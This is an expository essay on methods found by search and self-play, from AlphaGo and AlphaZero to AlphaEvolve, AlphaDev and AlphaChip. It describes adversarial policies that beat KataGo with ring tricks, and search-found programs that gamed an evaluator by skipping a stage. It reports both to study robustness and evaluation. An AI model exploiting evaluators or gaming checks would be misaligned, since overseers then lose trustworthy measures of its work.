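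In AlphaZero, the search also trains the network. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns to predict the search's moves, as well as the winner of each game. The better network then improves the search. The program learns only from positions that arise when it plays itself, which affects its weaknesses.

The original AlphaGo learned first from about 30 million positions in human games, then from about 30 million games against itself. As *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it played 4.9 million games in its three days of training. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with 44 million training games for chess. The technique is therefore fairly general, although each game needs its own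 trained network.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives AlphaZero's speed as 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish's as 70 million. Much of AlphaZero's skill must therefore lie in how its network judges positions, and people might be able to learn some of that.

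### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth. According to *Game 2 · Move 37*, a personal web page about the game, this looked wrong because classical theory favoured the third and fourth lines for taking territory, and a stone on the fifth leaves the opponent too much territory between it and the edge.

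One of the English-language commentators thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its developers, said he had never seen a person play it. But a press report reposted on cur.at says he was puzzled for only about ten seconds before he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Players still explain it in much the same way, saying that Black gives up territory at the edge for influence in the centre. That explanation uses ordinary Go ideas, but it wouldn't let a reader predict that this point was better than its neighbours.

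*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture quotes a stronger claim, that "no experienced human player would ever have played it". The estimate can't support this. About 325 points were empty, and a strong player would seriously consider only a few of them. Most of the others must therefore have had very low probabilities too, and move 37 was remarkable because it was good as well as improbable.

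People can also find such moves. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which a professional commentator quoted in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* called "really brilliant". AlphaGo had reportedly given that move, too, a probability of 1 in 10,000.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui five months before the Lee match seemed far less original. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* describes familiar openings, some mistakes, and cautious moves that are inefficient by the standards of today's programs. The developers retrained the program between the two matches, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra self-play contributed to its new style.

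After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes this and adds that AlphaGo Zero then beat that version 89–11. Other evidence suggests that people had been making progress. Researchers found that, over 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, even before such programs existed. Similarly, in chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

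### Seventy years of professional moves

Human players agreed with Go programs much more often after 2017, when strong programs became publicly available. The best-known change was an early invasion of the corner at the 3–3 point, which teachers had long discouraged. Players could copy a few openings without playing better, so *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of about 5.86 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

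They used KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, to judge the first 60 moves of each game. A move's quality is

100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move),

with both rates in percentage points. If KataGo's choice would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the player's move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database, and subtracted its number from 60. A departure at move 10 therefore scores 50.

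Allowing for differences between players, quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The novelty score, which had been falling because a growing database leaves fewer unused openings, also jumped then.

The evidence that novelty caused the improvement, as the study's title suggests, is weaker. Before 2016, the first new move of a game scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, controlling for player and move number. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so new moves were still about 0.1 points worse. Each game also has only one such move, so in a 60-move game it accounts for only about 3% of the total improvement. New moves might still lead to positions in which people play better, but the regression doesn't test that.

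Their definition also helps to put move 37 in context. In 99% of the games, the sequence was already new by move 21, so nearly every move as late as move 37 had never been played in exactly that position. A claim that move 37 was new therefore has to be about the type of move.

Shin and colleagues checked more carefully whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the others improved too. So did moves after the 20th, when memorised sequences have usually run out, and replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record. Players could still have memorised good second choices or another program's recommendations, but memory alone seems unlikely to explain all these results.

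A before-and-after comparison can't establish that programs caused the improvement, because other things may have changed at the same time. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from two other studies. In one, the quality of play stayed flat until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with larger gains among younger players. The other compared professionals who had access to such a program with professionals serving in the Korean army, who did not. Only those with access improved significantly. This comparison comes much closer to an experiment, although military service could have held back the soldiers' play in other ways.

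Using KataGo as the judge is also a problem, because players who adopt a program's style may get higher scores even where the program is wrong. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure tension on the board and tests this measure at four search depths. Such a test can detect noise from too little search, but not a mistake that KataGo makes at every depth.

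### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go players chose what to study themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead extracted particular ideas from the chess program and tried to teach them to top players.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so these positions probably involved something the program had learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with several that it rejected. At every step of a line, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. One of the layers they used has 16,384. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, for which

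v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)

at every step they compared, where v·z means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Out of all suitable lists, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, which makes most of the weights zero. The result represents something that the preferred line contains more of, such as active pieces. For things that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

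Many of these "concepts" were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. They compared its improvement with the improvement from training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

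The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's games than from its responses to human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts. The test can show that an idea is poorly represented in a sample of human games, but it can't rule out that some player has had it.

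The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

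| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, which involved valuing space above material, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed one afterwards.

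Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But if the concepts are independent, the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but it would be much less certain than it appears from the published standard error.

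The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, although the researchers had made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of the program. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a surprising move, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. The study also didn't test whether the lessons helped the players in real games.

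### The ring of stones

Programs that can teach professionals may still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The new program was trained much like AlphaZero, except that it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

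Their first adversary exploited a rule by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary.

The new adversary program found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. A person can count the empty points touching the ring and see that it is in danger. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the whole ring.

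This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions per move, enough for KataGo to play far better than any person. It still won 72% at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it found a variation that worked.

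In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions, which had by then run for longer. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against an adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program trained with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network. New adversaries beat all three.

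| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
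| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo could not then recapture, because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

The defences did make attacks harder. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Afterwards, the separately trained adversary did well only when KataGo searched little, though the adversary had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it attacked.

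KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The vision transformer was also defeated, so this type of network is probably not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. If both copies of a program misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to exploit the other's mistake, so the training games contain little to correct it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that an equally strong program trained in another way would avoid the problem.

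They propose training against many different opponents, for example with Policy Space Response Oracles, or changing the program during an attack. A separate 2024 study found that a network combining both designs was more resistant to ring positions, but not immune. No later published defence appears to have solved the problem, though KataGo's latest networks may be harder to beat than those in the table.

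### People and programs learning the same trick

People learned the attack from the adversary quite easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have since used the attack against several more programs.

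Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, when Leela Zero was searching 100,000 positions per move. The adversary had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, because it kept predicting the replies KataGo would make. Pelrine had adapted a strategy that the adversary used rather rigidly, and made it work against opponents the adversary had hardly ever beaten. This is clearer evidence of learning than the grandmasters' puzzle scores, since Pelrine had to win whole games against opponents that had not been used to teach him the strategy.

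The defence is even easier to learn. Tseng and colleagues say that people can readily explain to novices how to avoid losing a ring, and that small changes in the ring's shape make little difference to novices. KataGo still failed when the shape changed, even after training on many examples. It can therefore judge the safety of groups extremely well in ordinary games without having learned the general rule that a beginner uses. Like VeLO on very large models, it failed on cases its training had hardly covered.

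Professionals can still learn from KataGo despite this weakness. Large rings are rare in their games, and the program's advice has passed a severe test in the positions that usually occur, because KataGo beats everyone who plays normally. But its strength in those positions didn't reveal the weakness, which researchers found only when they trained an opponent to look for one.

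## Found methods in everyday use

A Go player can ignore a program's advice, but a company that builds a found method into its software usually runs it without anyone reviewing each result. Its engineers have to repair the method when it fails and adapt it when conditions change, so they have good reason to prefer methods they can read.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule that ranks the machines available for a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

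score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule avoids machines on which the job would take a much larger share of one free resource than of the other. The terms c and m favour machines with more free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 free processors and 32 GB of free memory scores −2.5, and one with 4 processors and 16 GB scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 16 GB scores −5.8. Two such jobs would fill that machine's memory and leave 16 processors idle.

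The search scored rules in a simulator, using past records of Google's workloads. The researchers then tested the best-scoring rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it in all of Google's data centres. They report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and that measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. By May 2025, the rule had been running for over a year.

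Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. Novikov and colleagues say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The rule was also fairly safe to try, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine too small for it.

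The rule is short and readable, but it is tailored to Google's workloads and machines, so another company would have to test it again. Even this code misleadingly calls c and m "residuals", although they measure what the job would take, not what would remain.

### Kernels, circuits and the one-year report

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix sizes from real use, searched for a tiling rule on half of them and tested it on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. Changing the tiles doesn't change the mathematical operation,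 so the engineers didn't have to prove a new multiplication method correct.

The saving in engineers' time is less certain. The white paper says that AlphaEvolve reduced several months of work to days, while DeepMind's announcement says it reduced weeks of work to days.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It made the change in Verilog, the language chip designers use, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google included the change in an upcoming chip, but software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement. The example shows that engineers could adopt a change found by search, but not that the chip would have been worse without it.

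In DeepMind's one-year report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design. They say it found better rules for managing caches (small, fast stores of data) in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. One customer, FM Logistic, reported that its routes became 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year, which implies that the routes in question total only about 150,000 km a year.

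The same report quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. Engineers can check a circuit's output exactly, so readability may matter less for a circuit than for a scheduling rule. The report gives no details of the circuit, so outsiders can't judge how hard it is to understand.

All these figures come from Google or its customers. Google has a strong incentive to measure its own computing costs accurately, but it also sells access to AlphaEvolve, and outsiders can't repeat tests on its private workloads.

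### AlphaDev and the missing instruction

Outsiders can inspect the sorting routines found by AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system based on AlphaZero. Many programs sort long lists by breaking them into very short ones, so routines for three, four or five items run extremely often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which AlphaDev builds a routine by adding one processor instruction per move. AlphaDev gets rewards for correct results and for short or fast routines.

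The best routine that people had for three items used 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. Suppose positions A, B and C hold 3, 2 and 1. The older routine works as follows:

1. Compare B and C, and swap them if they are out of order. The positions now hold 3, 1 and 2.
2. Compare A and C. Put the larger number, 3, in C. Keep the smaller number, 2, in a spare register and copy it into A.
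3. Compare the spare number with B. Put the smaller, 1, in A and the larger, 2, in B. The result is 1, 2, 3.

AlphaDev's routine leaves out the copy into A in step 2. Step 1 ensured that C was at least as large as B, so if the spare number is smaller than B in step 3, it must be the number already in A, and no copy is necessary. If the spare number isn't smaller than B, the routine moves B into A, overwriting whatever was there. In the example, A holds 3 until the last step replaces it with 1. The routine only has to compute min(A, B) for the first output, instead of min(A, B, C), because B ≤ C.

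The researchers also ran an exhaustive search, which took more than three days, and showed that no routine for three items could use fewer than 17 instructions if it used only the types of instruction allowed to AlphaDev. In July 2023, the programmer Cassio Neri published a routine that he described as shorter and faster.

AlphaDev's sorting routines needed work before a public library could use them. AlphaDev had written them as instructions for one family of processors, whereas Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, describes C library functions as decades of research "distilled into plain and portable code". Mankowitz and colleagues worked out what the routines did, rewrote them in C++ and submitted them for review, and LLVM's standard C++ library adopted them. AlphaDev's shortest routine for sorting five items had 42 instructions, against 46 for the human benchmark,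 but the team submitted a version based on a 43-instruction routine because that one produced faster C++ code.

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new code was up to 70% faster on lists of five items and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. Part of the gain came from avoiding branches, points where the processor must choose between two paths. Human-written sorting routines already used that technique, so the 70% doesn't measure the value of the missing instruction.

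The team also tested a simpler search that makes random changes to a program, giving it at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. It failed when it started from nothing, but when it started from a nearly optimal routine, it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five items with less computation. For these short routines, a good starting program could replace much of AlphaDev's learning. AlphaDev still did better on routines that handle lists of varying length.

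### The dispute over chip layouts

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* for arranging the parts of a chip. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning places large blocks, such as memory, one at a time. Conventional software then places the many smaller parts. The network's training score combines estimates of wire length, crowding and density. The researchers said the method took less than six hours and produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power, speed and area. Google used it for a new TPU.

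Outsiders couldn't repeat the main tests because the TPU designs were secret and Google had not released all the code. In 2022, another group inside Google wrote a paper arguing that simulated annealing, a much older search technique, did better with less computation. Google declined to publish it, saying it didn't meet the company's standards. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of the method and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually beat it. Kahng later retracted a favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* on the original paper. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-software company Synopsys, also published a long critique.

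Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not run the method as published. They said the group had skipped pre-training, which trains the network on other chips first, and had stopped training too early. The group had also used half as many graphics processors, one-twentieth as many of the processes that collect experience, and older chip designs as tests. *Nature* had put a warning on the paper while it investigated, but removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum. Google said it had used the method, now called AlphaChip, in three more generations of TPU.

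The objection about pre-training is serious, since the method is supposed to improve as it trains on more chip blocks. But Google had pre-trained its network on secret TPU blocks and didn't release a pre-trained network until 2024, so the San Diego group could not have repeated the pre-training. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests its engineers find it worthwhile, but doesn't show that it beats well-tuned simulated annealing on the same designs. A fair test would give both methods the same modern chips and computing budget, and have people outside Google measure the finished layouts.

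AlphaChip also shows that an organisation can use a method that its engineers can't read. The network proposes a layout once, and engineers can check the layout's timing, power and wiring before manufacture, so they can reject a bad one without understanding the network. Borg, however, has to rank machines continually, and nobody could check every choice this way.

### Computer systems research in simulators

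Many of the programs that schedule jobs, route data and balance loads began as university research. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to improve on such programs for 11 tasks, using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. A typical search took a few hours and cost no more than $20, not counting the hours or days people spent preparing it. The table shows six of the results.

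| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on cheap, interruptible cloud machines | Published policy | 7% more savings on average |
| The same task across several regions | Policy adapted by the team | 26% lower cost |
| Spreading the parts of a language model over processors | Unpublished company program | Equal balance, calculated 5 times as fast |
| Reordering tables for language-model queries | Published algorithm | Similar quality, 3 times as fast |
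| Moving data between clouds | Published algorithm | Same cost |
| Compressing a language model | Unfinished research method | Similar size, 14.2% worse at predicting text |

The first result has a simple explanation. Cloud companies sell spare machines at a discount but may take them back at any time, and each restart wastes time. When a job is behind schedule, the published policy uses any cheap machine, even one the company is likely to take back soon. The found policy tracks recent availability and, if the deadline allows, waits for a more stable machine. It has many more conditions and settings than the published policy, but Cheng and colleagues say they readily understood all the solutions in their case studies. They didn't test whether other engineers could understand them.

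These gains come from benchmarks and simulators, not from systems in everyday use. The simulator for spreading a model over processors had 168 lines of code, and the one for database transactions assumed that every operation takes the same time. A real system may have delays and failures that such simulators leave out. The paper also gives two different speed-ups for spreading a model, 5 in the case study and 2 in the summary table.

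Cheng and colleagues warn about overfitting. When they scored cloud policies on only one pattern of machine availability, the resulting policy did worse on other patterns. They recommend varied tests that include unusual cases. In their main search for a cloud policy, they used 30% of the recorded patterns for feedback but reported the final result on the full set, including that 30%, so the test was only partly held out.

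Cheng and colleagues also found candidates that gamed the evaluator. In a task about detecting failures in teams of AI agents, some programs skipped a stage of the evaluation and still got high scores. They advise measuring correctness, speed and robustness separately, and adding tests designed to expose cheating. They also suggest starting with quick, rough tests, then moving to more realistic simulators and finally the real system.

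A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how reliable the searches are. It ran three search systems on ten tasks, with two language models and three repeats of each combination. Every run had 100 steps, whereas the original search for a cloud policy had 400. With both language models, OpenEvolve's policies for that task now cost more on average than the published policy, while those from another system, GEPA, cost 3% to 6% less. No system improved on the human result for moving data between clouds, where the first paper had reported a tie.

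In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, responded to the first paper by questioning how much of systems research such results represent. Cheng and colleagues had limited their claims to performance problems, and they estimate that algorithms for improving performance are the main contribution of just over a third of papers at leading conferences.

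### What gets rejected before release

Methods in everyday use are a biased sample of what searches find, because people reject many candidates before release. An engineer who can't work out why a program fails on certain inputs has little reason to install it, even if its average score is excellent. A fragile program may fail its first test on new data, and that failure, like most failed searches, will probably go unreported. Anthropic's report of an unsuccessful trial of an agent-found method on a production model is a rare exception.

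Suppose searches find 1,000 useful methods, of which 300 are readable. If companies release 20% of the readable methods and 2% of the rest, 60 readable methods and 14 opaque ones will reach users. About 81% of the methods in use will be readable, although only 30% of the methods found were.

People can also select for readability before they see any results. Google chose to search over code for its scheduling rule, which ruled out an opaque neural network. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's users can also have a language model grade programs for simplicity and discard those that fail. When users apply such a filter, the winning programs are readable partly because the users asked for simple ones.

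Deployed methods therefore show that a search can find useful, readable methods, but not how often it does so without pressure for readability. To estimate that, a company would have to keep every candidate program that passed its performance tests and record why engineers rejected any of them, including whether they couldn't understand the program or didn't have time to study it.
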